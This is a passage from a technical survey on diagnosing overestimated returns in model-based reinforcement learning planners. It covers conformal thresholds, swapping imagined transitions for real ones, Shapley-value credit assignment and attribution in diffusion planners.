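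The real door might be stiff and open on 5% of pushes. It might also be locked, with the model predicting a 0.05 chance of opening only because it learned from too few doors. The jump is the same in both cases, because every quantity in the formula comes from the model. If success is worth 20, the plan's true value is 1 if the door is stiff and 0 if it is locked.

Carrying out the plan once would hardly help, since it fails 95% of the time even at the stiff door. Only re-checking the step itself can separate luck from error, and it may take many tries. A stiff door has a slightly less than 5% chance of staying shut for 59 pushes in a row. If the door is locked, the engineer has to correct the model, but if it is stiff, the model is right and the fault is in the planner, which treats a one-in-twenty chance as a certainty.

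Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows how the same distortion arises when a task has rewards instead of a single success event. His tutorial gives each step a probability exp(r) of being "optimal", where all rewards are zero or negative, and conditions on every step being optimal. The logarithm of the chance that all remaining steps are optimal then serves as a value function V, and the value of an action is

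Q(s, a) = r + log E[exp V(s′)].

A standard planner would use r + E[V(s′)]. Using the log of the expected exponential of V(s′) instead lets one very good outcome outweigh many bad ones. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.05 and −20 otherwise, while a safe action always gives −10. The gamble's average reward is −19, but the formula gives it a value of log(0.05 + 0.95e⁻²⁰), or about −3, so the planner prefers it to the safe action. The −3 is in effect a penalty of 3 nats for assuming good luck.

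Levine corrects this by holding the transition probabilities fixed, so that conditioning changes only the actions. This restores the ordinary average over next states, which makes the gamble worth −19. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead infers a whole policy from its expected return, so it averages over chance before conditioning. Deterministic environments need no such correction, because each action has only one possible next state. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues show that several rival kinds of inference give the same result in such environments.

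Fixing the probabilities removes assumed luck but not model errors. At the locked door, the planner would still value the push at 5% of 20, so the false gain would fall from 20 to 1 instead of disappearing.

### Agents that mistake luck for skill

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated the problem in return-conditioned agents such as Decision Transformer. These agents learn from recorded trajectories to predict the action taken, given the state and the return that followed. An engineer then specifies a high return, and the agent takes the actions it predicts for that return.

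One test used a game with three actions and records of random play. One action always returns 1. Another returns 1 half the time, but its average return is −2.5. Among the recorded games that returned 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used the gamble. An agent that has learned these proportions perfectly and is asked for a return of 1 therefore gets ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average. More records of random play would not change the proportions.

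Paster and colleagues found the same in a version of the puzzle game 2048 that pays 1 for making a 128 tile. The return-conditioned agent's best average return was 0.57, and increasing its data twentyfold, to 5 million frames, made no difference. Their own system, ESPER, reached 0.81. It groups trajectories so that knowing a trajectory's group does not help predict the environment's random outcomes, then conditions on each group's average return.

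They also prove that an agent of this kind can reliably reach a goal if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. In the notation above, h(s′) must equal E[h(s′)] at every step, so none of the rise in log h comes from luck.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* proves that an agent that exactly copies the actions from successful trajectories is never less likely to succeed than before. In the gambling game, copying them raises the chance of receiving 1 from 1/2 under random play to 5/6. But the agent cannot copy the luck in those trajectories, so an engineer who reads the requested return as a forecast would expect 1 and get −0.17 on average.

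### Errors in the transition, the reward and the terminal value

If a re-check rules out luck, the engineer still has to find which part of the system is wrong. One way is to carry out the plan and apply the learned reward or cost to the states the agent actually reaches.

Jia and colleagues did this on Metaworld, where most failures came from candidates that the planner had scored too favourably. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan had a better cost than a randomly chosen failure. This was 0.94 when they computed the cost from the real final image, but 0.54, hardly better than guessing, when they used the predicted image. The errors were therefore in the predicted outcomes, not in the cost function.

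*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports the opposite on a task with a drawer. It tested planners whose reward function, or scorer, came from preference labels. When the planner searched harder, the scorer's estimate of the executed episode rose sharply while the true return fell. The estimate covered states the robot had actually reached, so transition errors cannot explain why it was high. On another task, and with labels from people, the estimate of the executed episode fell too. The paper interprets this as a sign that the plans looked good only at planning time, another case of the optimizer's curse.

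A reward error may result from an earlier transition error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* divides reward error into the reward model's error on correct states and the further error from applying it to imagined states that have drifted from the correct ones. Retraining the reward model on real states would reduce only the first part.

Value errors can look much like transition errors. *Planning with Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) describes a household simulation in which the value function favoured turning right, as if the path to an object were clear, although a table blocked it. In another task, the value function rated the job as finished while a green star was still in the wrong place. Such errors were frequent when the system was fine-tuned on only 100 trajectories.

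*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* indicates how large an inflated terminal value can be. Its offline planners steered a simulated robot between hazards to a series of goals. The paper measured their return gap only on plans made at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, so that rewards after the end would have a weight below 5%. The gap was similar for every planner.

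| Planning horizon | Predicted minus received return |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 steps | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 steps | 2.41 to 2.56 |

This is large for the task. In the main 10-step tests, the two sampling planners earned about 1 per episode on the easier course and 0.5 on the harder one.

An excess was expected because of how the terminal value was fitted. Errors were weighted 0.7 when the training target was above the network's estimate and 0.3 when it was below, so the estimate settled above the average target. The targets varied with the recorded action, so the network learned roughly what the better actions in the data would earn. The planner earns less than that whenever its actions are worse. The terminal value also included the whole bonus for reaching a goal, because the bonus had been removed from the predicted rewards during training.

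This explanation may be incomplete. If the terminal value were too high by the same amount at every horizon, discounting would shrink an excess of 2.1 at 10 steps to about 1.7 at 30 steps. The measured excess grew instead. Errors in the imagined steps could account for the growth, but each horizon also had its own world model, so the experiment can't show whether they did.

An engineer who used the same value network as the baseline would see little of the problem in the jumps, because a baseline error that is the same in every state almost cancels. Jia and colleagues note that an error shared by all candidates does not change which one the planner picks, so the excess might not harm the planning either.

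### Setting a threshold

Ordinary plans have jumps too, so an engineer has to decide how large a jump must be to justify a re-check. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, calibrates this limit using rollouts known to be ordinary, which could be imagined rollouts of recorded action sequences whose real results matched the predictions.

The engineer records the largest jump in each of n such rollouts and sorts these maxima from smallest to largest. The threshold is the maximum in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 99 rollouts and α = 5%, it is the 95th. The largest jump in a new rollout from the same source then exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. The method uses one maximum per rollout because every step in a plan can raise a false alarm. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of 50-step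 plans would contain at least one.

Several robotics papers apply versions of this rule to other scores. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) switches to a backup controller when the highest predicted chance of a spill in an imagined rollout is too high. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrate a limit on the model's uncertainty about each imagined transition. They record a high quantile of each trajectory's scores instead of the maximum, which tolerates a few unusual steps. In their example, a simulated car enters a forbidden region that is missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car reappears somewhere safe.

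What the threshold can catch also depends on whether it is constant and whether the scores are smoothed. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls a constant threshold simple but conservative. For example, if jumps are normally large when a task is completed, a constant threshold has to allow equally large jumps everywhere else. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) smooths its scores over 50 steps before applying the threshold. This suits failures that last, but it would reduce a one-step jump to about 4% of its height.

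The guarantee covers only false alarms, not faults that the threshold misses. To estimate how many it misses, an engineer needs plans known to fail. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) compares successful and failing action sequences from the same start, and reports how often the model gives a failing sequence a value above 0.5. An engineer could use such pairs to count how many false gains stay below a jump threshold.

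The guarantee also fails if the planner's actions differ from those in the calibration data. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this with a published world model and 192 recorded transitions of a real robot arm. They calibrated error limits to cover 90% of transitions, using mostly small movements, but the limits covered only 55.0% when tested on mostly large ones. Giving more weight to the calibration cases that resembled the new ones restored coverage to 90.9%, but reduced the effective sample size from 500 to about 73. The test was mild in one respect, because both sets came from the same 192 transitions. Reweighting can't help if a planner chooses actions unlike any on record, because no calibration cases resemble them.

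The threshold must also be higher when the planner chooses among many candidates. If 5% of ordinary plans exceed it by chance, about 15 of 300 independent candidates will, and the planner is likely to pick one of them because a large jump raises the predicted return. To keep the chance that any of the 300 exceeds the threshold at 5%, the rate for each plan must be about 0.017%. If the largest jumps are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this moves the threshold from 1.6σ above their mean to 3.6σ, or to 4.4σ for 9,000 candidates. Without assuming a normal distribution, setting the threshold by dividing the 5% equally among 300 candidates requires at least 5,999 ordinary rollouts.

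Calibrating on selected plans takes less work. The engineer runs the complete search from many starting states, keeps the winning plans that a trusted simulator or a real test confirms, and sets the threshold from their largest jumps. Each search then counts as one case, so 99 confirmed winners are enough for the 5% rule above. This also works for CEM, whose candidates are not independent, and for gradient-based planners, which have no fixed number of candidates. Liu and colleagues point out that each gradient step can improve the real outcome, increase the model's overestimate of the return, or both, so the calibration searches should run for as many steps as the real ones. If model errors lead the planner to bad plans from most starting states, few winners will pass confirmation, and the engineer will have to re-check every selected plan.

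## Swapping imagined steps for real ones

A poor baseline can make the predicted return jump at the wrong step. An engineer can avoid baselines by replacing one imagined transition with the real one, keeping the rest of the plan, and recomputing the return. If the return drops sharply, the original prediction depended on the imagined transition. Watching more executions can't replace this test, because the cause of a failure may lie in actions the agent never tried, as *Dual-Frontier* proves.

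There are two ways to make the swap, and they can identify different steps as faulty. The simpler one is to patch the record. In the wall example, the imagined and real rewards are both −1 at each of the first four steps, but at step 5 the imagined reward is +19 and the real one is −1. Patching step 5 therefore cuts the predicted return from 15 to −5, while patching any other step leaves it unchanged.

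The other way is to rerun the rest of the plan from the real outcome. If the environment supplies step 3, the return is again −5, because the agent is still in front of the wall. Swapping any other single step leaves the return at 15, because the model predicts those steps correctly. Rerunning therefore finds the step that put the agent somewhere it could not have gone, whereas patching finds the step with the wrong reward. It requires a simulator that can start from imagined states, though, and patching needs only two recordings.

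### Patching the record of a video game

*Events, Not Pixels* replaced steps in the imagined rollouts of Atari world models with real ones. Each test starts from 36 real frames and a list of recorded actions. The world model predicts the next 60 steps and the game emulator replays the same actions, so the two rollouts differ only in whether the model or the game produced the frames. A detector then identifies from each pair of consecutive frames whether the player gained a reward, lost one or reached the end of the game. Each game has its own detector, which has no memory and was frozen after training. Returns count every reward as +1 or −1 and use a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The return error is the average absolute difference between the imagined and real returns over 400 tests.

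The study compared four patches:

- The event patch restores the real frames wherever the real game gave a reward or ended, along with the transitions just before and after.
- The random patch restores the same number of transitions, chosen by chance.
- The complementary patch restores everything outside the event patch.
- The full patch restores every transition. It still leaves some error, mainly because the detector misreads some real frames.

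The random patch is needed because events can take up much of a rollout. In the game Krull, events and their neighbours cover 58.5% of the steps. For a world model called Simulus, the event patch removed 93% of the return error, but a random patch of the same size removed 78%. Only the difference of about 15 percentage points is evidence that the error is concentrated at events.

The study covered 26 games and three published families of world models (DIAMOND, IRIS and Simulus), plus three Breakout models of its own. The measurements passed its reliability checks in 44 game-model pairs. The event patch beat the random patch in 39 of the 44, by a median of 44 percentage points. It removed a median of 70% of the return error, compared with 17% for the random patch.

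The effect was especially clear in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. For DIAMOND, the event patch replaced an average of 2.8 of the 60 transitions and removed 69% of the error. The full patch removed 86%, and the random patch increased the error by 4%. The neighbouring transitions were essential. The score on the screen changes shortly after the player earns the point, and patching only the exact step of each event increased the error.

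A patch can increase the error if it fixes only one of two mistakes that had cancelled out. Suppose a model misses one real point and invents another. Its total is right, and restoring only the missed point makes the total wrong by one. The table shows how much the effects of patches can vary.

| Game and model | Steps in event patch | Error removed: events | Error removed: all other steps | Error removed: random |
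|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, Simulus | 4.6% | 72% | −16% | 1% |
| Krull, Simulus | 58.5% | 93% | −3% | 78% |
| Boxing, DIAMOND | 19.6% | 12% | 72% | 19% |
| Seaquest, IRIS | 10.7% | −26% | 43% | 7% |

Pixel error was a poor guide to the faulty transitions. Patching the transitions with the largest pixel error removed 15% of the return error, a little less than patching at random. Two other measures of image similarity did no better, at 11% and 15%. The event frames had slightly less pixel error than the others, with a median ratio of 0.85. A missed contact between ball and paddle affects few pixels but can decide a point.

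The result does not depend much on the detector. Many world models also predict rewards themselves, and the event patch still did better than the random one in all 25 pairs where that prediction was reliable on real frames.

### Missed rewards and invented ones

DIAMOND on Boxing is an exception. Its average imagined return was 6.67, while the true average was 2.31, and most of the error lay outside the real events. One would expect this if the model predicts points where the real game gave none. But the result depended on using the detector to read the rewards. With DIAMOND's own reward model instead, most of the error moved back to the real events.

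In 33 of the 44 pairs, the event patch removed much more error than the complementary patch, so most of these models fail by missing real rewards. The study also checked whether the models had placed the rewards slightly too early or too late. Its own simple Freeway model showed 9.1% of the rewards at the right step, and accepting rewards up to eight steps away raised this only to 15.3%, so most of the missing rewards were absent rather than mistimed. A diffusion model trained on the same data showed 94.3% of the rewards and cut the return error from 0.60 to 0.15. The improvement came from the network's design, since the same network trained to make a single deterministic prediction also kept the Freeway rewards.

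This evidence is indirect for an engineer looking for a false gain, because the actions came from recordings and no planner had searched for actions that the model overrates. A planner will tend to pass over a plan with a missed reward, since the plan looks worse than it is. The plans it picks by mistake are more likely to contain invented rewards. The event patch would leave those in place because it restores only the steps where something really happened, but the complementary patch would remove them. The Boxing pattern may therefore be more common in optimised plans than it was in this study.

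Missed rewards still affect planning, because a good plan with a missing reward can rank below a worse one. The study had world models rank eight plans from each of 150 game states. In one Ms. Pac-Man state, DIAMOND predicted the same return for all eight, although their real returns differed. Seven game-model pairs passed the reliability checks for this test. The event patch improved the ranking in all seven, and the median loss from choosing the top-ranked plan fell from 0.565 to 0.141 on a normalised scale. A random patch barely changed the ranking. Eight more pairs from three other games gave the same result. The test shows that event errors can change a planner's choice, but it used fixed sets of eight plans, so it doesn't show what happens in a search over thousands of candidates.

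### Two faults that each spoil the plan

Swapping one step at a time can mislead when a plan has more than one fault. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for opening a drawer and then lifting out a cup. The learned model predicts that both steps succeed, but the drawer is locked and the cup is too heavy to lift. Either fault alone would make the plan fail.

| Drawer step | Cup step | Return |
|---|---|---|
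| Model | Model | 10 |
| Real | Model | 0 |
| Model | Real | 0 |
| Real | Real | 0 |

If the engineer starts from the imagined rollout and makes either step real, the return falls by 10. The two drops add up to 20, twice the return gap. If the engineer starts from the real rollout and puts in either one of the model's steps, the return stays at 0, so neither step appears to be at fault. As with the two walls, a fixed order of swaps gives the right total but assigns all of it to one step. *MOPO* (2020), which presents a method for training agents in learned models, proves the telescoping lemma by swapping in the model's steps from first to last. This order would assign the whole gap to the cup.

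The Shapley values that gave each wall an equal share come from the theory of cooperative games and average over all the orders. Let g(Z) be the gain in return when the steps in the set Z follow the model and the others follow the environment. In a plan of T steps, the Shapley value of step t is

φₜ = Σ_Z [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] · [ g(Z with t added) − g(Z) ],

where the sum runs over every set Z that does not contain t, and |Z| is the number of steps in Z. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the steps in Z come before t.

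With two steps, each fraction is ½. For the drawer step, Z is either empty or contains only the cup step. Adding the drawer step to the empty set gains 0 − 0 = 0, and adding it after the cup step gains 10 − 0 = 10. The drawer step's Shapley value is therefore ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5. The cup step's value is also 5, and the two values add up to the gap of 10.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, used these values to divide the credit for a result among an agent's actions. They note that Shapley values are the only division in which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable steps get equal shares, and a step that never makes a difference gets nothing.

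A step's share can differ from how much the prediction would change if the step were repaired. Each share here is 5, but correcting the model's prediction about the locked drawer lowers the predicted return by the full 10. The shares also don't show how the faults combine, since each fault would still get 5 if the plan failed only when both were present. Single swaps distinguish the two cases, because making one step real lowers the imagined return to 0 here but would leave it at 10 if both faults were needed. The single-swap results are therefore worth keeping alongside the Shapley values.

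### Finding the steps by repeated halving

*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley values to the difference between an agent's return in a model and its return in the real environment. The method starts from a real rollout, replaces some of the real transitions with the model's, and reruns what follows. The agent reacts to the new states, whereas the actions in a fixed plan would not change.

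These hybrid rollouts have to hold randomness fixed. If every rerun drew new random events, a change in return could come from the swap or from the new events. A hybrid rollout therefore copies the recorded transitions as long as it is in the same state as the recording and takes the same action. After a swap leads it to a different state, it draws new outcomes, and it resumes copying if it returns to the recorded state. This treats the random events in one state as independent of those in another, an assumption that fits poorly when the same event, such as a gust of wind, would have hit the robot on either path.

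Trying every combination of steps in a 50-step plan would take 2⁵⁰ rollouts, or about 10¹⁵. Li and colleagues reduce the number by testing long blocks first. Suppose a run has 100 steps and only step 70 matters. The algorithm cuts the run in half and treats each half as one player, so it needs only four hybrid rollouts, in which the model supplies neither half, the first, the second or both. Steps 1 to 50 get a Shapley value of zero, so the algorithm discards them. It then cuts steps 51 to 100 in half and repeats the test. After seven rounds the blocks are single steps, and the total is 7 × 4 = 28 rollouts.

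With more faults, more blocks survive each round. Li and colleagues say the number of rollouts grows with 2ᴷ log T, where K is the number of steps that matter. But once the faults lie in separate blocks, every cut leaves two blocks per fault, so trying all combinations takes 4ᴷ rollouts per round. In one of their runs, which had 1,000 steps and faults at steps 37 and 364, both faults lay in the same block for the first two rounds and in separate blocks for the other eight. The first two rounds would take 4 rollouts each and the other eight 16 each, for a total of 136, which matches the reported number.

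The tests allowed 100 rollouts per round, enough to try all combinations of six blocks. The algorithm has to sample combinations when there are more than three well-separated faults, and the method loses its advantage when there are many small faults.

Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds every step that matters if only a few steps affect the return and their effects all have the same sign. If instead one error lowers the agent's return by 6 and another in the same half raises it by 6, swapping the whole half changes nothing, and the algorithm discards both. Li and colleagues suggest a second pass that uses the absolute size of each change, but this would miss the same pair because the total change for that half is still zero. They expect such cases to be rare, since systematic model errors usually hurt an agent optimised for the model.

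The proof also holds only if noise in the estimates and interaction between faults are small. In the first round, the algorithm averages the effect of a single step over half the run, so even a small disturbance can hide it. For a run of 1,000 steps, the proof requires noise and interaction to total no more than about 0.2% of the smallest effect the algorithm must find.

Three faults are enough to break this condition if each one alone spoils the plan. If the gap is 10, each fault has a Shapley value of 3.3. Two of them in one block should have a combined value of 6.7, but the block gets only 5 because it counts as one of two players. The algorithm would probably still find them, since 5 is far from zero, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The guarantee would seldom apply on a noisy robot.

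### Planted faults in Pong, CoinRun and MiniGrid

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm using an ordinary game simulator in place of a learned model and a copy of that simulator with planted disturbances in place of the real world. They could therefore remove the steps that the algorithm flagged and check whether this restored the original return.

In Pong, the disturbances were blackouts, moments when the agent saw an empty screen. The agent won 21 points in the undisturbed game and 15 with the blackouts. Most blackouts did no harm, because the agent recovered within a few moves. The algorithm attributed the lower score to two of them, at steps 536 and 1,311. The first did not affect the score until around step 600, more than 50 steps later. A patch based only on rewards would have targeted the lost point instead of the blackout.

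| Length of Pong run | Rollouts with halving | Rollouts without halving |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 28 | 750 |
| 300 steps | 34 | 4,200 |
| 500 steps | 132 | Over 5,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 148 | Over 5,000 |
| 3,000 steps | 156 | Over 5,000 |

Removing the blackouts identified as the cause restored the full return at every run length. Without halving, the Shapley estimates found the cause reliably only in runs of up to 300 steps. The test also shows that holding random events fixed matters. At 300 steps, the plain Shapley estimates, which held them fixed, succeeded in 100% of the trials. A version of SHAP, a common method for explaining predictions with Shapley values, redrew the random events in each rollout and succeeded in 20%.

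In runs of 500 steps or more, a second step kept a small non-zero value although it contained no blackout. Carrying it through the rounds raised the number of rollouts about fourfold, from 34 to 132. Li and colleagues ruled this step out by removing it, which left the return as low as before. An engineer should make the same check before trying to repair a step with a small share of the blame.

The 100% score on Pong is also less independent than it seems. Nobody knew beforehand which blackouts mattered, so Li and colleagues started at the top of the algorithm's own ranking, took the fewest blackouts that restored the return, and gave the other methods the same number of guesses. Restoring the return shows that these blackouts were enough to explain the loss, but a different set might also have explained it.

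Experiments in CoinRun, a platform game, covered two other kinds of fault. In one version, collecting a coin gave −10 instead of +10 while the picture stayed the same, so comparing images could not have found the fault. In the other, a gust of wind cut some of the agent's jumps short. The algorithm recovered the whole loss in both versions at every length up to 1,000 steps, using 28 to 276 rollouts.

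The longest test used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. An agent walked in circles around a small room before going to the goal, and the disturbed version subtracted 0.1 from the reward at one, two or five random steps. The algorithm found the penalties in runs of up to a million steps with at most 2,000 rollouts, 100 in each of 20 rounds. Without halving, the estimates needed more than 100,000 rollouts for five penalties in only 500 steps.

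This test measures efficiency much more than diagnostic skill. Penalties do not change where the agent goes, so their effects add up, and they all have the same sign. In a learned model, however, one wrong prediction changes the states in which all later predictions are made, and small errors may occur at almost every step. Li and colleagues list learned models as future work.

### Plans that a planner has chosen

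Neither study swapped steps in a plan that a search had optimised. Pandya (2026), in *pico-WAM*, swapped components of a working planner instead of steps in its plans. The task was again to push a T-shaped block onto a target. At each decision, the planner used a learned policy and a learned model to propose a 12-step plan, generated 256 variations and chose the one with the lowest predicted cost. Pandya measured coverage, the largest share of the target that the block covered during an episode.

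The experiment tested all four combinations of using the learned model or the exact simulator to propose plans and to score them. Scoring the learned model's proposals with the simulator raised coverage by 12.2 percentage points, with a gain in each of 15 training runs. Scoring the simulator's proposals with the learned model produced no detectable gain. The planner was therefore generating better plans than the ones it chose. In a separate check, Pandya replayed chosen plans in the simulator. They made 1.2 pixels of progress on average, although the model had predicted 10.9.

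This is direct evidence of false gains in optimised plans. It does not show where in the 12 steps they arose, because the simulator replaced all the predictions behind a score at once. Since the plans are so short, an engineer could look for the source by swapping single steps in the winning plan. That would take far fewer simulator steps than exact scoring, which needs 3,072 (256 × 12) per decision.

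Swapping every transition at once is a useful first test. If the gap remains, the fault lies elsewhere, for example in the terminal value. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found an extreme case in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied agents that train on recorded data and short rollouts in a learned model. When they replaced the model with the true dynamics, existing methods failed completely on most tasks.

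The estimated values exploded, although the rewards in the rollouts stayed below 10. The cause was a group of states that the agent could reach only at the last step of a rollout. Training used the values of these states as targets for earlier states but never corrected them, since no rollout continued from there. In a small test environment, correcting only these values solved the problem. Swapping imagined transitions for real ones could not have revealed the cause, because every transition was already correct.

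The search can also fail when the model is exact. In Pandya's experiment, the planner normally started each search from a new proposal, which gave 89.9% coverage. When it started from the previous plan instead, coverage was 49.4% even with the exact simulator. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) added the same planner to two agents with similar architectures. On a trotting-dog task, the planner lowered one agent's score by 207 points and raised the other's by 80, even though the first agent's return predictions had about a twentieth of the second's error. The paper attributes much of the harm to inflated values, which it traces to the same mismatch between planner and policy that Lin and colleagues described.

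Swaps are easiest in a simulator. Li and colleagues saved and restored the complete state of each game, and Pandya rebuilt the physics at every step so that replays would match. A robot can repeat a list of actions, but its surroundings never return to exactly the same state, and nobody can place it in a state that exists only in the model's prediction. If the environment is random, the engineer also has to repeat the real step many times, as with the stiff door, to tell a model error from bad luck.

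## Attribution when one network scores or generates the whole plan

An engineer can rerun a plan from a swapped step only with a model or simulator that predicts onwards from the new state. Diffusion planners such as Diffuser have no such model, because they generate the whole trajectory at once. To trace a false gain in such a plan, an engineer has to divide the output of a single return network among hundreds of steps.

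### Differences between successive return predictions

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, found a way to do this for networks that process a sequence one step at a time. Their aim was to help agents learn when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, predicts the return of the whole episode after each step. If Fₜ is its prediction after t steps, the credit for step t is

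cₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁.

The credits add up to the last prediction minus the first. With γ = 1, they are also jumps with a learned baseline, because an accurate prediction of the full return is the reward so far plus the expected return still to come. At each step, this prediction changes by the reward plus the change in baseline value. Suppose a network predicts the full return in the wall example, and its value for each position is the best return the agent could really get from there.

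| Steps seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted full return | 8 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Credit for the latest step | – | −2 | −2 | +11 | 0 | 0 |

The method works only if the network is trained to predict the full return at every step. If training scores only the final prediction, the earlier ones can take any value. The network might output 0 for four steps and then 15, which would give all the credit to step 5, though the credits would still have the right sum. A network that processes the whole plan at once has no intermediate predictions to subtract.

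Even with the right training, the network may predict the return from a later state and ignore the action that caused it. If a game shows the score on screen, for example, the network can predict the return from the last frame alone. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away. To counter it, they give the network the differences between consecutive steps. For Atari games, the input is the pixel differences between consecutive frames, along with the current frame.

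A network without memory can also assign false credit, because it has to estimate the return afresh from every state, and each new error looks like a gain or a loss. A recurrent network tends to make similar errors at neighbouring steps, so they mostly cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next, as a constant error in the baseline value does.

RUDDER learns from completed episodes and assigns any remaining difference between its predicted return and the true return to an extra step at the end. This correction isn't possible for an imagined plan, which has no true return. RUDDER's prediction just after a wall crossing may also be arbitrary, like a critic's value there.

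The experiments measured how well agents learned from the credits. On 52 Atari games, agents with RUDDER learned faster than the baseline agent in 32 games and more slowly in 20. In Bowling, where the reward comes at the end of the episode, RUDDER moved it to the actions that steered the ball. This result is plausible, but it comes from one game and doesn't measure how often the credits fall on the right step.

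### Why other divisions of the return can miss the fault

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, cut each episode at a random point and train a network to give the two parts values that add up to the return. A step's credit is the value of the episode through that step minus its value through the previous step. This resembles RUDDER, except that the value of the first part is meant to cover only the reward already earned, not the return still to come. If the method recovers the environment's own rewards, its largest credit for the wall-crossing plan is at step 5, as with a baseline of zero.

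Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, point out that the problem has no unique answer, because there are far fewer recorded returns than transitions. Their method learns a reward for each step by predicting the return from K randomly chosen steps out of T and scaling up the sum. They prove that this adds a penalty to the usual squared error:

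T² · Var · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)),

where Var is the variance of the learned rewards within the episode. Take two ten-step plans that each return 10. If every step earns 1, the variance and the penalty are 0. If one step earns 10 and the rest earn nothing, the variance is 9, and with K = 5 the penalty is 100. The method therefore favours smooth rewards. In the experiments this was crucial to how well agents learned, but it works against an engineer who is looking for one bad step.

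### Adding noise to a plan and restoring it

Diffusion planners offer another source of evidence, because the network that generates a plan can also judge whether the plan resembles its training data. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, add a large amount of noise to a finished plan, let the diffusion model remove it, and measure how far the restored plan is from the original. They repeat this with different noise and call the average distance the restoration gap:

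gap(τ) = E ‖τ − restore(τ + noise)‖,

where τ is the plan. Their reasoning is that the model can rebuild a feasible plan from pieces like those in its training data. A plan that goes through a wall has no such pieces, so the model restores it to something else. In a large simulated maze, plans that crossed walls did have larger restoration gaps than normal plans. Lee and colleagues also prove limits on the rates of false alarms and misses, but the proof assumes that the model's estimated noise direction is already clearly larger for infeasible plans than for feasible ones.

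Computing the gap for every half-finished plan would be slow, so a second network, the gap predictor, was trained on 500,000 generated plans to estimate it. During planning, the gradient of this estimate steers the plan towards a smaller gap while the return network steers it towards a higher return. The table gives normalised scores. The last column shows the scores with an added regulariser based on attribution maps, which the next subsection explains.

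| Task | Diffuser | With gap predictor | With map regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped | 108.6 | 108.8 | 109.5 |
| Maze2D-Large | 123.5 | 135.4 | 143.9 |
| Block stacking, average | 48.8 | 58.2 | 61.0 |
| Locomotion, average | 75.3 | 81.2 | 81.6 |

The gain was largest in the large maze, where Diffuser produces more infeasible plans.

To find the responsible steps, Lee and colleagues computed attribution maps for the gap predictor, which score each transition by its influence on the predicted gap. In the maze, the maps highlighted wall crossings and abrupt changes of direction. When a robot arm knocked over its tower while placing the last block, the maps highlighted the movements that broke it. In successful plans, they did not highlight ordinary picking and stacking.

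An engineer would want to find steps like these, but Lee and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They did not measure how often the highest attribution fell on a known fault, although a maze's layout shows exactly where a plan crosses a wall. They compared three attribution methods only by the planning score each one led to. In the large maze the scores were 143.9, 143.8 and 142.7, with standard errors of about 1.5, and three quite different maps could have produced scores this similar.

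The maps also explain why a plan is infeasible, not why its predicted return is high. An abrupt turn may be impossible for the agent and still add nothing to the predicted return. To find a false gain, an engineer would have to check that the highlighted step also raised the predicted return.

### A regulariser that flattens the map

Like any learned score, the gap predictor makes errors that a planner can exploit. When Lee and colleagues gave the planner a larger budget, the plans guided by the predictor alone got worse. They therefore added a penalty on the attribution map's total variation, the sum of the sizes of the changes between consecutive steps. The penalty rests on the hypothesis that a large restoration gap comes from a run of transitions rather than a single one. If so, an isolated peak in the map is probably a predictor error.

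For example, a map with a single peak of height 1 has a total variation of 2. Spreading the same attribution evenly over ten neighbouring steps reduces the total variation to 0.2, so the penalty is ten times as large for the map with the single peak.

This conflicts with the search for a faulty transition, since one wrong prediction can ruin a plan. The conflict may be milder in the large maze, where a plan has 384 steps and a wall crossing probably takes several of them. But some block-stacking plans contained faults that could fit into one transition, such as a robot arm that jumps to a new position.

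The rise from 135.4 to 143.9 does not establish that the hypothesis is true, because the penalty could help just by keeping the planner away from the predictor's errors, whatever the real faults look like. The penalty also makes the planner search for plans with flat maps, so a plan could keep a one-step fault that its map no longer shows. A map from a second gap predictor not used in planning would be better evidence of whether the plan has such a fault.

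Lee and colleagues also tried a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real plans from generated ones. They found it good at identifying infeasible transitions but too focused on local details to judge a plan as a whole. When used to guide planning, it reached only 127.0 in the large maze. But its local focus could help an engineer who wants to find one bad step.

### Scoring the early steps one at a time

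A more recent method, SAGE, gives each transition its own score, so there is no total to divide (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*). It works with planners that generate many candidate plans and pick the one with the highest predicted return.

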